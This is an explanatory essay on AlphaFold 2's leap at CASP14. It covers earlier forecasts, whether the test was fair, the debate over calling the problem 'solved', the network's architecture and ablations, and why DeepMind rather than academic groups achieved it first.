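Forecasts made before CASP14 provide a baseline that doesn't depend on fitting a line afterwards. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi allowed for two more rounds of progress at the same pace, which would have brought the mean score on free-modelling targets to about 85 in 2022, though he saw no real reason to think the pace would hold without new ideas. AlphaFold 2 passed that level in 2020, two years earlier than this forecast.

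After CASP14, some people on Twitter quoted the 2018 post as a correct prediction, but AlQuraishi firmly disagreed. He had expected a median backbone error of 4 Å by 2022, and the runner-up's results suggested to him that this was about right. He had not expected an error of 1.6 Å until the end of the decade, if it was possible at all without simulating the physics. He also had not expected most targets to score above 90 until the late 2020s. AlphaFold 2 was seven to ten years ahead of these expectations. When he first heard that DeepMind would call the problem solved, he guessed a median score of about 80.

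The two forecasts cover different stages. He thought the field would get the overall shape right fairly soon and then need many more years for the details, but AlphaFold 2 did both at once. The longer forecast is weaker evidence because he says he didn't include it in the 2018 post, and he reported it only after seeing the result.

CASP's organisers had similarly assumed that atomic accuracy would require some representation of the physics, so in 2008 they added a category for refinement, in which entrants try to improve an existing model. In 2020, only four refinement methods improved their starting models on average, and none brought a model near the accuracy that AlphaFold 2 reached directly. The organisers concluded that their assumption had been wrong.

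### The field without DeepMind

CASP14 would have been a year of solid progress even without AlphaFold 2 (group 427 in the tables), since the other groups passed the level AlphaFold 1 reached in 2018. The second and third groups were close together, as leading groups usually had been. Contact precision, however, stayed at about 70%, perhaps because most groups had turned to predicting distances.

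Lupas and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80 on the hardest targets, while other groups' best models scored below 60. A 20-point gap would take four years to close at the usual 5 points a year, or about two years at AlphaFold 1's pace. These estimates are close to those in the first two rows of the table above, so a strong year for the rivals did little to reduce the lead.

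The field mostly failed to recognise how good DeepMind's models were before the CASP14 results were known. In 2020 the CASP community produced models of ten coronavirus proteins whose structures nobody had determined. Programs that estimate a model's accuracy then ranked the models for each protein. Experimenters later solved two of the structures, and DeepMind's models were by far the most accurate. Only one program had ranked a DeepMind model first, and for only one of the proteins. Many such programs favour models that resemble the rest, and the organisers suspect that DeepMind's were too different.

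### Was it a fair test?

The CASP14 targets were harder than those of the previous few rounds, so easy targets don't explain the jump. A change in scoring may also have worked against AlphaFold 2. *Evaluation of template-based modeling in CASP13* points out that as predictors get better at placing domains relative to one another, assessors are more likely to score the domains together, which is a harder test.

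DeepMind also tested the system on 3,144 protein chains that entered the PDB after it had finished collecting training data, excluding proteins with a close relative in the training set. The median backbone error was 1.46 Å, again with the worst 5% of residues left out. That is higher than in CASP14, but these were whole chains, in which a small error in the angle between two domains can move many atoms a long way. The system was therefore also accurate on proteins outside the 92 CASP domains.

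Human help is another possible explanation, since AlphaFold 2 entered as a human group. The team says it ran almost everything automatically and intervened significantly for three proteins.

- T1044 is an RNA polymerase with 2,180 residues, and nine shorter targets were pieces of it. The network had trained on stretches of 256 residues, and when it predicted the full chain it left one piece almost unfolded. The team predicted pieces separately, using alignments cut from the full-length one, and gave some of these models back to the network as templates for the whole chain. The average GDT_TS of the nine pieces rose to 85.4, from 67.4 when the network had predicted each piece from its own alignment.
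- For ORF8, the first alignment had only 19 sequences. The team found five more and ran a modified network that gives several alternative answers.
- T1024 is a transporter that switches between an inward-facing and an outward-facing shape. The first five models were almost identical, so the team forced the network to produce the other shape too. That turned out to be the one the experimenters had found.

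Together these interventions raised the average score over all domains by 1.14 points. By the end of the contest the team had retrained the network on stretches of 384 residues. After that, the submitted entry's first-choice models scored only 0.01 points higher than the automatic system's, though DeepMind made this comparison itself, outside the blind test. Even the full 1.14 points would be a small part of a 28-point rise.

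Some of the assessors wondered whether the leading entrant had cheated. When they met the organisers online in August 2020, they knew it only as group 427, and Nick Grishin said it was either close to solving the problem or had "cheated somehow". Lupas's group offered a test that nobody could cheat on. For almost ten years it had held X-ray data on T1100, a membrane receptor from a heat-loving microbe, but it couldn't determine the structure because it lacked the phases. Molecular replacement can supply them if a predicted model is accurate enough. It fits the model into the crystal in place of the unknown protein and calculates approximate phases from it.

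AlphaFold 2's models of the receptor T1100 had a GDT_TS of around 80 and were accurate enough to solve the structure easily. The next best models, which scored about 55, had the right overall fold but too many local errors to be good starting points. No structure of the receptor existed, so no entrant could have copied one.

CASP14 models helped solve three difficult crystal structures and a cryo-EM structure. Randy Read's group later checked other targets and found only two for which no model was good enough for molecular replacement. These results test the jump in accuracy without relying on GDT_TS.

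### When the experiment may be wrong

Only five of AlphaFold 2's predictions scored below 70. Three of these proteins were parts of larger complexes, and experimenters had determined the structures of the other two by NMR. An apparent failure may therefore be partly an error in the experimental structure.

That explanation favours the predictor, but researchers could test it for the NMR proteins by going back to the raw measurements. For T1029, Gaetano Montelione's group found that AlphaFold 2's model fitted the measured distances between atoms better than the experimenters' own structure did. The group then reanalysed the data, using the prediction as a guide, and its new structure agreed with the prediction at a GDT_TS of 89. Because the prediction guided the reanalysis, this second result is not fully independent. The other NMR protein, T1027, moves between several shapes, and AlphaFold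 2 may have predicted one of the less common ones.

Experimental quality also makes the gap between easy and hard targets difficult to interpret. About 90% of the TBM-easy structures came from high-resolution X-ray data, while most free-modelling structures came from low-resolution X-ray data, cryo-EM or NMR. The organisers can't say whether AlphaFold 2 predicted proteins without templates less accurately, or scored lower on them because experimenters had measured their structures less accurately. If measurement was the cause, AlphaFold 2's true accuracy on hard targets was above 87, and its lead in years was slightly larger.

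One prediction corrected an error in the experimental structure of a target, where the experimenters had matched the sequence to the density map incorrectly. The prediction exposed the error by showing which of two neighbouring prolines had a *cis* bond, found in only about one proline in 15.

### Was the problem "solved"?

The jump was limited to single chains. In CASP14's category for complexes, 39 groups modelled 22 assemblies, and the organisers describe the progress since 2018 as small. AlphaFold 2 scored only about 50 on one subunit of a bacterial flagellum. In the flagellum, each copy of the subunit forms part of its neighbour's fold, and CASP had not told entrants how the copies fit together. Large single chains could also be hard to predict. No group's model of all of T1093, a polymerase subunit with three domains, scored above 70, although some models of each domain did.

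John Moult, who runs CASP, nevertheless closed the conference by saying that the structure prediction problem for single chains was solved. In their paper, the organisers made the same claim about single proteins that have an ordered shape. The assessors put "solved" in quotation marks on their slides. The word was sensitive in this field because several groups had reported decisive advances around 1990 that failed in practice, and some had apparently "predicted" structures they already knew. CASP began as a response to those claims.

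Much of the argument is about how accurate a solution has to be. The organisers consider that the best models of 2018 had already solved the classical problem for most targets, if getting the overall fold right is enough. AlphaFold 2 added accuracy close to that of experiments. AlQuraishi thinks that, given a list of related sequences, it gets within 3 to 4 Å of the true structure for more than 90% of ordinary single chains. He calls that a solution because he now sees the remaining cases, such as complexes and proteins that bind metals, as engineering problems that might take great effort but can be solved.

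AlphaFold 2 still depends on the sequences of related proteins, though much less than its predecessors did. One objection is that a protein folds without this information, so a true solution shouldn't need it either. The organisers reply that in CASP14, unlike in 2016 and 2018, accuracy on free-modelling targets did not fall when the alignment was shallow. DeepMind's larger tests do show a fall below about 30 sequences, but with many exceptions, and ORF8 scored 87 with only 24 sequences.

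Bouatta and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2 learned mostly from crystal structures, so it may be best to treat its output as the shape a protein takes in a crystal, which can differ from its shape in a cell. Lupas and colleagues regard most of the objections as semantic and accept the basic claim for most proteins. They also note that AlphaFold 2 did not predict how a protein moves, what it binds or how it responds to its surroundings, all of which its sequence determines.

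Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, studied 530,495 proteins and found that experimental work on protein structures increased overall. Where AlphaFold 2 gave a usable prediction of the whole protein, the number of experimental structures deposited rose by 41%, and follow-up structures of proteins already studied rose by 64%. Biologists might have stopped determining structures by experiment if they had treated the problem as fully solved, and AlQuraishi expected demand for crystallography to start falling after three to five years.

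## What did AlphaFold 2 do differently?

AlphaFold 2 is a single neural network that takes an alignment of related sequences and returns the coordinates of every atom except the hydrogens. It replaced the two-stage approach of AlphaFold 1 and its rivals. DeepMind published the design in *Nature* in July 2021, with the code and weights. Almost every part had a precursor, and the evidence suggests that the jump in accuracy came from many improvements that reinforced one another.

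T1024, the CASP14 transporter that switches between two shapes, is a useful example of how the system works because DeepMind described its prediction in detail. The protein has 408 residues in two domains.

### The alignment table and the pair table

The program starts by searching sequence databases and the PDB. In their CASP14 paper, Jumper and colleagues report that it found 5,702 related sequences and 88 good templates for target T1024. The search settings also let in some unrelated sequences, which DeepMind accepted because the network had trained on alignments with the same fault.

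The network keeps its working data in two tables. The alignment table has a row for each sequence and a column for each residue. The pair table has a row and a column for each residue, so for T1024 it has 408 × 408 = 166,464 cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers. The lecture notes *AlphaFold* give the length of this list as 256 in the alignment table and 128 in the pair table. Training determines what these numbers represent. A cell in the pair table can hold anything about two residues that helps to predict the structure, whereas a cell in AlphaFold 1's distogram held only the probabilities of different distances.

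A very deep alignment would make the alignment table too large, so the program groups similar sequences into clusters and gives a row to one randomly chosen member of each. It adds the templates' inter-residue distances to the pair table and their torsion angles to the alignment table as extra rows. If it finds no template, it leaves that information blank.

Earlier systems reduced the alignment to co-evolution statistics, such as the couplings of a Potts model, and gave those to a network. Such statistics describe only pairs of positions. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* suggests that a network given the full alignment can also find patterns among three or more positions and discount unrelated sequences. AlQuraishi wrote this before DeepMind had published any details, and he notes that simpler methods had already used raw alignments.

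### Attention

The network moves information around its tables by attention, a technique from machine translation. To update residue i, it computes a list of numbers called a query for that residue, and a key and a value for every residue j. It then mixes the values, giving more weight to residues whose keys match the query:

wᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ( qᵢ · kⱼ / √c )

update for i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here c is the length of the query and key lists. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. For two residues with scores of 2 and 0, the weights would be 0.88 and 0.12. Training adjusts how the network computes queries, keys and values, so nobody has to specify in advance which residues affect each other.

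In 2017, researchers introduced the Transformer, a network built mainly from attention. Others soon applied it to protein sequences, where attention can link any two residues in a single step. Structure predictors had mostly stayed with convolutional networks, which process the distance map in small neighbourhoods. Bouatta and colleagues consider this a poor fit for proteins, because residues far apart in the chain are often in contact. AlphaFold 1 spaced out the inputs to its filters to cover more of the map, which in their view reduced the problem without removing it.

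### How the Evoformer updates both tables

The main part of the network, which DeepMind calls the Evoformer, is a stack of 48 blocks, each with its own weights. Every block refines both tables and passes information between them in both directions.

Within the alignment table, attention runs along the rows, from one position of a sequence to another, and then down the columns, from one sequence to another at the same position. Splitting attention this way reduces the computation needed, and computer vision researchers had already used the same method, called axial attention, on images. In the row step, the network adds a number derived from the pair table to each attention score. If the pair table indicates that residues 20 and 95 are close together, the network can mix more information between those two columns.

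The network uses an outer product to update the pair table from the alignment table. For each pair of positions, it takes the two lists of numbers that represent them in a sequence, multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, and averages the products over all the sequences. Suppose one number in each list is +1 for a positively charged residue and −1 for a negatively charged one. If positions 20 and 95 always carry opposite charges, the product of these numbers is −1 in every sequence, so the average is −1. If the charges vary independently, the products tend to cancel out and the average is close to zero. The network can therefore detect the linked mutations that co-evolution programs look for, but it learns which properties to compare.

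Earlier networks had used an outer product once, to convert sequence data into pair data. AlphaFold 2 repeats it in all 48 blocks, so a better pair table leads to a better reading of the alignment, which improves the pair table again. This repeated exchange between the two tables was the new element in AlphaFold 2. The MSA Transformer, which researchers at Facebook developed at about the same time, also applies attention to a whole alignment.

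### Triangle updates

The pair table can contain contradictions. The distances between any three points must obey the triangle inequality, meaning no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two together. If residue 20 is 5 Å from residue 60, and residue 60 is 6 Å from residue 95, then residues 20 and 95 must be between 1 and 11 Å apart. If the table puts them 20 Å apart, no structure can match it. In T1024, each pair of residues forms a triangle with each of the other 406, and the pair's distance must be consistent with all of them.

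The Evoformer therefore updates each pair using the other two sides of its triangles. It does this partly by multiplication. AlphaFold 3 kept the operation, and its documentation page *model architecture* gives a simplified form, where z is a cell of the pair table:

zᵢⱼ ← zᵢⱼ + Σₖ zᵢₖ ⊙ zⱼₖ

The symbol ⊙ means that the network multiplies two lists number by number. Suppose one number in each list is 1 if two residues touch and 0 if they don't. The product is then 1 only when residue k touches both i and j, so the sum counts the neighbours that i and j share. Two residues with five shared neighbours are probably close together. The numbers in the trained network don't have such simple meanings, but multiplication lets the network combine evidence in the same way. The network also runs a version with zₖᵢ and zₖⱼ, because the table stores the pair (i, j) separately from (j, i).

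The Evoformer also uses triangle attention. To update the pair (i, j), it gathers information from all pairs (i, k) that share residue i, and the remaining side (j, k) affects how much weight each one gets. For T1024, comparing every pair with every other pair would take about 28 billion comparisons. Comparing only pairs that share a residue reduces this to about 68 million.

DeepMind originally developed triangle multiplication as a less computationally demanding replacement for triangle attention. Jumper and colleagues report that networks with either one alone reach high accuracy, and that networks with both are more accurate.

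Neither operation forces the distances to obey the triangle inequality. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021), AlQuraishi, who reviewed the *Nature* paper before publication, writes that many researchers, including his own group, had been trying to impose such rules mathematically. AlphaFold 2 only makes it easy for related distances to influence one another, and the network learns the rest during training. He considers this a general lesson for building scientific knowledge into a network.

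### Invariant point attention

After the last Evoformer block, the structure module produces the coordinates. It works from the pair table and from the first row of the alignment table, which represents the target protein itself. It treats the backbone of each residue as a small rigid triangle of three atoms with its own position and orientation. Jumper and colleagues write these as a frame Tᵢ, made up of a rotation Rᵢ and a shift tᵢ. A point x, measured from residue i, then has the position

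Tᵢ∘x = Rᵢx + tᵢ

in the coordinates of the whole structure.

All 408 triangles start at the same point and face the same way. Eight blocks then move them into place. The review *AlphaFold2 and its applications in the fields of biology and medicine* notes that these blocks share one set of weights, so the module repeats the same operation eight times. The module doesn't have to keep neighbouring residues joined, so all the triangles can move at once. In a program that folds an intact chain, turning one bond swings everything beyond it, which makes it hard to correct a loop in the middle. Small additional networks predict the side-chain angles.

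The module bases each movement on invariant point attention (IPA), which takes positions in space into account. MindSpore, a machine-learning library that includes a version of IPA, gives the weights in a form close to this:

aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ( w [ c₁ qᵢ·kⱼ + bᵢⱼ − c₂ Σ ‖Tᵢ∘q′ᵢ − Tⱼ∘k′ⱼ‖² ] )

The first term is ordinary attention, and bᵢⱼ comes from the pair table. For the last term, the network computes several query points q′ and key points k′ for each residue, measured from that residue's triangle. Suppose it places a query point 6 Å from residue 20 and a key point at the centre of residue 95. If the centre of residue 95 is at the query point, the penalty is zero. If it is 5 Å away, the penalty is 25c₂, and residue 20 receives less information from residue 95.

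A protein in solution has no fixed orientation, so a prediction shouldn't depend on how the coordinates are turned. IPA guarantees this. Rotating or shifting the whole structure doesn't change the distances between points, so the attention weights stay the same. The module also calculates each residue's next movement relative to its own triangle, so the movements turn with the protein. The network therefore doesn't have to learn the same arrangement again for every orientation.

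Other researchers had begun to build rotation-aware networks in the mid-2010s, and extended them to three dimensions in 2018. Most early versions relied on spherical harmonics, functions that describe patterns on a sphere, and took a lot of computing power. In 2020, Fabian Fuchs and colleagues combined the idea with attention, but Bouatta and colleagues judged that this version needed too much computing power for a whole protein. AlQuraishi thinks the real inspiration for IPA was the Structured Transformer, a protein-design network by John Ingraham and colleagues that gives each residue its own reference frame. In its paper, DeepMind also mentions a related protein-design method, and says that IPA replaces that method's fixed geometric measurements with learned points.

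### RGN, NEMO and end-to-end training

AlphaFold 2's network produces the final structure, so training can adjust every part of the network to reduce the error in that structure. The database search is the only major step outside the network. In a two-stage system, the predicted distances may be inconsistent with each other, so the second program has to find a structure that compromises between them. AlphaFold 2 avoids this problem by predicting atom positions, which always give a consistent set of distances.

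Two earlier systems, RGN and NEMO, had used end-to-end training. AlQuraishi's RGN read the sequence along the chain and built the structure piece by piece from predicted angles. It took milliseconds, but it couldn't correct a mistake once made. NEMO, by Ingraham and colleagues, started from a rough structure and moved it through about 200 steps of simulated physical motion, guided by an energy function the network had learned.

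Neither system was competitive, because both worked from single sequences or limited evolutionary data. AlQuraishi now thinks this may have been a strategic mistake. AlphaFold 2 combined end-to-end training with the full alignment. Its structure module also refines the predicted structure over several steps, as NEMO did, but the steps don't have to imitate physical motion.

The Oxford blog post *AlphaFold 2 is here* also points out that AlphaFold 2 needs no optimisation algorithm to build its structure. DeepMind does run a short energy minimisation afterwards to repair broken bonds and overlapping atoms, but this doesn't improve the GDT_TS.

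### The frame-aligned point error

End-to-end training needs one number for how wrong a structure is. AlphaFold 2 uses the frame-aligned point error (FAPE), which DeepMind introduced with the system. The calculation places the predicted triangle of one residue on top of the true one, moves the rest of the model with it, and measures how far each atom is from its true position. It repeats this for every residue and averages the results:

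FAPE = average over k and i of min( d, ‖Tₖ⁻¹∘xᵢ − (Tₖᵗʳᵘᵉ)⁻¹∘xᵢᵗʳᵘᵉ‖ )

Here k is the residue whose triangle the calculation lines up, xᵢ is the position of atom i, and d is a cap on the error. Tₖ⁻¹ converts a position into coordinates measured from residue k.

Suppose a predicted structure has two domains of equal size, each perfect on its own, but the angle between them is badly wrong. When the calculation aligns the predicted and true structures on a residue in the first domain, every atom in that domain has an error of zero, and the atoms in the second are far from their true positions. The reverse holds for residues in the second domain. If errors are capped at 10 Å and all the errors between domains exceed the cap, half the errors count as 0 and half as 10 Å, so the FAPE is 5 Å. Without a cap, the wrong angle could far outweigh smaller errors inside the domains during training.

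FAPE also distinguishes a protein from its mirror image. Suppose an atom should be 3 Å above the plane of a residue's triangle. In the mirror image it is 3 Å below, an error of 6 Å, even though all the distances between atoms are correct. In its paper, DeepMind describes FAPE as the main reason AlphaFold 2 produces structures with the correct handedness.

### Recycling

When the network has finished a structure, it feeds the structure and its processed tables back into the first Evoformer block and runs again. It repeats this three times, so each protein goes through the whole network four times. DeepMind calls this recycling, and computer-vision researchers had used similar methods before. During training, the program chooses the number of passes at random and adjusts the weights only from the last one, so recycling adds little computation. The network therefore learns both to build a structure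 from scratch and to improve one that is nearly finished.

To see when the structure emerges, DeepMind froze the trained network and attached a separate structure module to each of its 48 blocks. Four passes through the network gave 192 intermediate structures. T1024, which had thousands of related sequences, was close to its final shape after the first few blocks, although the packing of its two domains took longer to settle. ORF8, which had only 24 related sequences, went through several arrangements and needed almost the full depth of the network.

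Nothing in the training makes these sequences of structures follow the physical process of folding, although they look like a film of it. They suggest that when the alignment is deep, the network quickly finds the overall shape from co-evolution. AlQuraishi suspects that when the alignment is shallow, the later blocks rely more on general knowledge of how proteins pack together. The paper similarly suggests that the network needs the alignment mainly to find the approximate structure and much less to refine it.

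### The confidence score and the templates

The final output includes a confidence score for each residue, called pLDDT. It is the network's estimate of the prediction's lDDT, an accuracy score from 0 to 100 based on the distances between nearby atoms. In a test on 10,795 recent protein chains, a fitted line gave a true score of about 89 for chains with an average pLDDT of 90. The correlation was 0.76, so the true scores of individual chains could differ noticeably from that estimate.

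DeepMind ran five trained versions of the network on each CASP14 protein and ranked the predicted structures by this score. The top-ranked structures averaged 88.0 GDT_TS, compared with 87.3 for all five, so the ranking helped but accounted for little of AlphaFold 2's lead.

For T1024, a transporter with two domains, AlphaFold 2's confidence was low around residue 200, in the section that links the domains. This correctly suggested that the domains could move relative to each other. To model the transporter's other shape, the team supplied only templates with that shape, but the prediction barely changed. When the team removed the sequence alignment, the network produced the templates' shape, and it still did so after they restored the 30 best sequences.

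In this case, at least, the templates made almost no difference when there was a deep alignment. Predictors had copied from templates for decades, and AlphaFold 2's only change to this practice was that its network determined how much to use them. David Baker's group had also fed templates into its network.

### Training on unlabelled sequences

DeepMind trained the network on PDB structures released up to 30 April 2018. It sampled proteins from large groups of similar sequences less often, so that heavily studied families would not dominate the training. The network trained for about a week on about 10 million examples, each a stretch of 256 residues, and then for about four days on stretches of 384 residues.

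The longer stretches greatly improved predictions of very large proteins. In the automatic prediction of the full RNA polymerase T1044, they raised the average GDT_TS of its nine pieces from 76.7 to 86.5.

While the network learned to predict structures, it also had to restore residues in the alignment that the program had hidden or changed at random. If position 20 is glutamate and position 95 is hidden, a network that has learned about opposite charges can guess lysine. The network therefore learns about co-evolution without being given a formula. The method comes from BERT, a language model that learned by filling in missing words.

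Known structures exist for only a small fraction of known sequences. To make use of the rest, DeepMind applied self-distillation:

1. It trained a first network in the usual way.
2. That network predicted structures for 355,993 sequences from a public database, and the team kept the predictions in which it had high confidence.
3. The team trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the PDB.

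The second network can learn from the first network's predictions because its task is harder. The first network predicted each structure from the full alignment, while the second is trained to produce the same structure from only part of the alignment and often only part of the protein. It therefore learns to predict structures from less evidence. The confidence filter matters because some of the first network's predictions are wrong. DeepMind adapted the technique from noisy student training, an earlier form of self-distillation.

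### What the ablations found

An ablation study removes one part of a system at a time and measures how much accuracy the system loses. For each removal, DeepMind trained a reduced version of AlphaFold 2 and compared it with the average of three ordinary versions. The tests used 87 CASP14 domains and 2,261 recent PDB chains for which templates provided little or no help. The main paper plots these losses but doesn't print the values. It gives numbers only for a separate test, in which the team left out sequence databases at prediction time without retraining the model.

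The table combines these numbers with the descriptions in the paper and in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*. BFD and MGnify are large databases that include sequences from environmental samples, such as soil and seawater.

| Change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leave out BFD | −0.4 GDT |
| Leave out MGnify | −0.7 GDT |
| Leave out both databases | −6.1 GDT |
| Keep only one type of triangle update | Still high, but lower than with both |
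| Remove IPA | Almost no change |
| Remove IPA and recycling | Considerable loss |
| Remove the hidden-residue task | Substantial loss for shallow alignments |
| Remove self-distillation | Considerable loss |

The IPA result surprised AlQuraishi most. Many people had expected this rotation-aware module to be central, but the network did nearly as well without it, predicting the coordinates directly from the target's row of the alignment table. Accuracy dropped considerably only when DeepMind also removed recycling, especially for proteins with few relatives. AlQuraishi concludes that IPA and recycling can both refine a rough structure, so either can largely make up for the loss of the other.

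Accounts differ on how much recycling matters. AlQuraishi says removing it alone makes almost no difference, but a reader of his post replied that the chart shows a large drop. The AlphaFold 2 paper says recycling "contributes markedly to accuracy", which supports the reader.

Removing parts one at a time can make each look less important than it is. Removing one database lowers the score by 0.4 points and removing the other lowers it by 0.7, but removing both lowers it by 6.1, because each contains much of the useful information in the other. The same problem affects the whole chart, so adding up the individual losses would not explain the 28-point rise on hard targets since 2018. Explaining that rise would require adding the new parts to AlphaFold 1 one by one, and DeepMind published no such test.

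The databases can't explain the lead over other groups either, because DeepMind had released BFD and several CASP teams used it. Without the databases, accuracy fell very little for most proteins, and the average dropped mainly because a few lost more than 20 points.

Other systems also suggest that no single idea was decisive. RGN and NEMO were trained end to end but were not competitive, and Baker's group used templates but finished far behind. AlQuraishi also changed his mind about what mattered most. In December 2020 he ranked the use of the raw alignment first, followed by end-to-end training and the rotation-aware module. After reading the full paper, he instead chose the way the network stores the whole structure in a single row of the alignment table. He estimates that the design contains enough new ideas for "six or seven solid ML papers" and attributes its success to how well they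 work together.

Later systems work without several of these parts. AlphaFold 3 replaced IPA with ordinary attention. Apple's SimpleFold uses only standard Transformer layers, and the blog post *Is attention all you need for protein folding?* describes it as a little less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but much faster. A system can therefore come close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy without the specialised geometry. That geometry may still have been important in 2020, when predictors could train only on the PDB and not also on millions of AlphaFold 2 predictions.

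## Why had no other group done it first?

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the same protein structures that every other group could download, and most of the supporting software was public too. Unlike other groups, DeepMind could risk abandoning a winning system and had enough computing power to test replacements quickly. Several university groups were already working on parts of the eventual design, and they would probably have reached AlphaFold 2's accuracy without DeepMind's help around the mid-2020s.

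### Data and software

The sequence databases, like the PDB, were public. According to the post by the Oxford Protein Informatics Group, publicly funded academic projects had also produced HHblits and JackHMMER, which find related sequences, and OpenMM, which carries out the final energy minimisation. The post's author writes that taxpayers had invested several orders of magnitude more than DeepMind had to spend. The only training data other groups lacked were the structures that DeepMind's own network had predicted from public sequences.

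No group could have bought a much larger set of real structures. *Know when to fold ’em* (Kahn, 2020) cites an estimate of 12 months and about $120,000 for a single crystal structure. At that price, doubling the archive of 170,000 structures would have cost about $20 billion. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold 2 team, told the Chicago Maroon that the scarcity of structures was the fundamental difficulty. The archive grows by about 14,000 structures a year, so the team had to design a network that learned more from each one.

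A later experiment suggests how much AlphaFold 2's design mattered. In *Nobel Laureate John Jumper*, a 2025 talk to startup founders, Jumper says that AlQuraishi's laboratory trained the AlphaFold 2 architecture on 1% of the available data and got results at least as accurate as AlphaFold 1's. He concludes that DeepMind's research was worth a hundred times as much data. That estimate applies only to reaching AlphaFold 1's accuracy, not AlphaFold 2's. Still, a rival with the right design could have matched AlphaFold 1, the 2018 winner, using a small fraction of the public archive.

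### What DeepMind tried

DeepMind started work on proteins in 2016, just after its program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, says in Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved* that the work began roughly the day after the team came home. The team first planned to use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, because it had worked for Go. AlphaGo had learned largely by playing against itself, but protein folding has no opponent to play against, and a protein has even more possible shapes than Go has moves. Kahn reports that the team soon made better progress by training networks on known structures, which led to AlphaFold 1.

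*Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction* (Jumper, 2024), the slides of Jumper's Nobel lecture, describes how the team next tried to predict structures without evolutionary information. One aim was to find out how to build physics into a network. The restriction also forced the team to throw away its highly tuned existing systems. The new network alternated between updating its estimates about the structure and moving the residues.

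DeepMind's new structure module did not work well enough alone, so around October 2018 the team fed it AlphaFold 1's predicted distances. The combination scored about 2 GDT points below AlphaFold 1, but the result strongly suggested that a network could produce the final structure directly. Other groups did not learn how AlphaFold 1 worked until the CASP13 conference that December. By the time they began to copy it, DeepMind already had an early version of part of AlphaFold 2.

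The team then restarted its work on the evolutionary data. It trained networks to fill in hidden parts of the alignment, using attention that alternated between the rows and columns. Jumper writes that this was "almost immediately better than our earlier work", and he credits the close match between the network's operations and the scientific problem. The team then joined this part to the structure module, which gave it the outline of AlphaFold 2.

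*The Prediction Problem*, the Association of Marshall Scholars' profile of Jumper, describes several months of rebuilding during which the new system was still worse than AlphaFold 1. DeepMind's leadership was telling the team that it should do really well on this problem, so Jumper was relieved when the new system finally edged ahead. The team tested every change on about 100 proteins that were new to the network and ranked each version against all earlier ones. Daily results let the team keep small improvements that would be hard to notice in a contest held every two years.

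Jumper said in his talk that replacing the older convolutional network with a Transformer made almost no difference. The gains came only after much experimentation and many further ideas, each with a moderate effect. This helps to explain why nobody else arrived at AlphaFold 2 by improving AlphaFold 1 step by step. A university group that tried the obvious substitution would have seen almost no improvement and had good reason to return to a design that worked.

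These accounts probably make the route look straighter than it was, because the winners gave them years later. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi warned that outsiders would hear only "a single distilled and beautified result" of whatever DeepMind had tried. The two setbacks are more believable because a team polishing its story could easily have left them out.

### Computing power

DeepMind trained the final model on about 128 TPUv3 cores, which took roughly two weeks by Jumper's account. TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks, and DeepMind equated these cores to roughly 100 to 200 GPUs, the graphics processors that most researchers use. At the CASP14 conference, the Baker and Zhang groups said they had trained their models on about four GPUs for a couple of weeks. The Oxford post describes the gap in computing power as about two orders of magnitude, though by DeepMind's conversion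 it was 25 to 50 times.

A group with four GPUs could hardly have trained AlphaFold 2. couteiral estimates that one training run takes about 50,000 hours on an A100, a fast GPU released in 2020. Four of them would take 17 months. A university group that started straight after CASP13 could have finished one run before CASP14, with no time to correct a mistake. The cost alone was not prohibitive. The Oxford author estimated that repeating the final run on rented machines would cost $25,000 to $200,000, and Jumper considers that run within the reach of academic resources.

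Finding the design cost far more than the final run. Jumper says the real cost of compute is "the cost of ideas that didn't work", and the Oxford author estimates that the total was probably several million dollars. The Oxford author also thinks a test that took Baker's group a month might have taken DeepMind a few hours. If DeepMind were 25 to 50 times faster, the same test would take about 14 to 29 hours, and the time saved would add up over two years.

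| | DeepMind | A group with four GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, in GPUs | 100–200 | 4 |
| Time for one test | 14–29 hours | 1 month |
| Tests in two years | 600–1,200 | 24 |

If one idea in 50 improved the system, the group with four GPUs would expect to find one useful idea every four years, while DeepMind would expect to find at least 12 in two years. These numbers only illustrate the ratio, because real tests vary in length and researchers can try many ideas on small models first. They also depend on the assumption that DeepMind used no more hardware for its experiments than for its final run.

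Hardware also limited which designs a group could consider. Attention needs a lot of memory, because the network has to hold a score for every comparison it makes. Eight TPUv3 cores came with 128 gigabytes, and the largest GPU the Oxford author knew of had 40. He believes that without suitable hardware nobody would have considered a design like AlphaFold 2's. AlQuraishi's experience supports this view. His group had spent two years on networks that refine a structure in three dimensions, and he writes that the work was slowed by how much computing power those networks needed.

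Computing power alone did not produce the leap, however. DeepMind also had Google's chips in 2018, when AlphaFold 1 finished only about 8 points ahead of the runner-up on the hardest targets. Baker's trRosetta then outperformed AlphaFold 1 with a smaller network. Tencent, which had ample resources, gained little from enlarging the 2018 design. More recently, couteiral points out, DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs has raised more than $2 billion to develop AlphaFold's successors, but in his view it has achieved only marginal improvements. Extra computing power helped teams much more when they used it to find a better design than when they used it to enlarge an old one.

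DeepMind also used a surprising amount of hardware for the predictions themselves. Hassabis said that each protein took a few hours to a few days on 5 to 40 GPUs. AlQuraishi called this "an insane amount" and could see nothing in the design that required it, unless the team was starting each prediction from many random points. DeepMind did run five trained versions of the network on every protein, which accounts for some of the computing. According to couteiral, AlphaFold 2 can predict a structure in minutes, so days of computing per prediction are unlikely to explain its accuracy.

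### How DeepMind and universities organise research

AlQuraishi considers organisation the most important factor after the people themselves. DeepMind's researchers had few administrative duties. They were professionals who had each mastered at least one discipline and stayed in the same job for years, whereas students and postdocs work in a university laboratory only temporarily. He accepts that universities have to work this way, because their main job is to train the next generation.

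Universities and DeepMind also reward people differently. Young academics need papers under their own names, so spending three years on one component of somebody else's system is risky for them. DeepMind's CASP14 abstract had 18 joint first authors. AlQuraishi considers that arrangement foreign to academia and concludes that university groups can never coordinate to the same degree.

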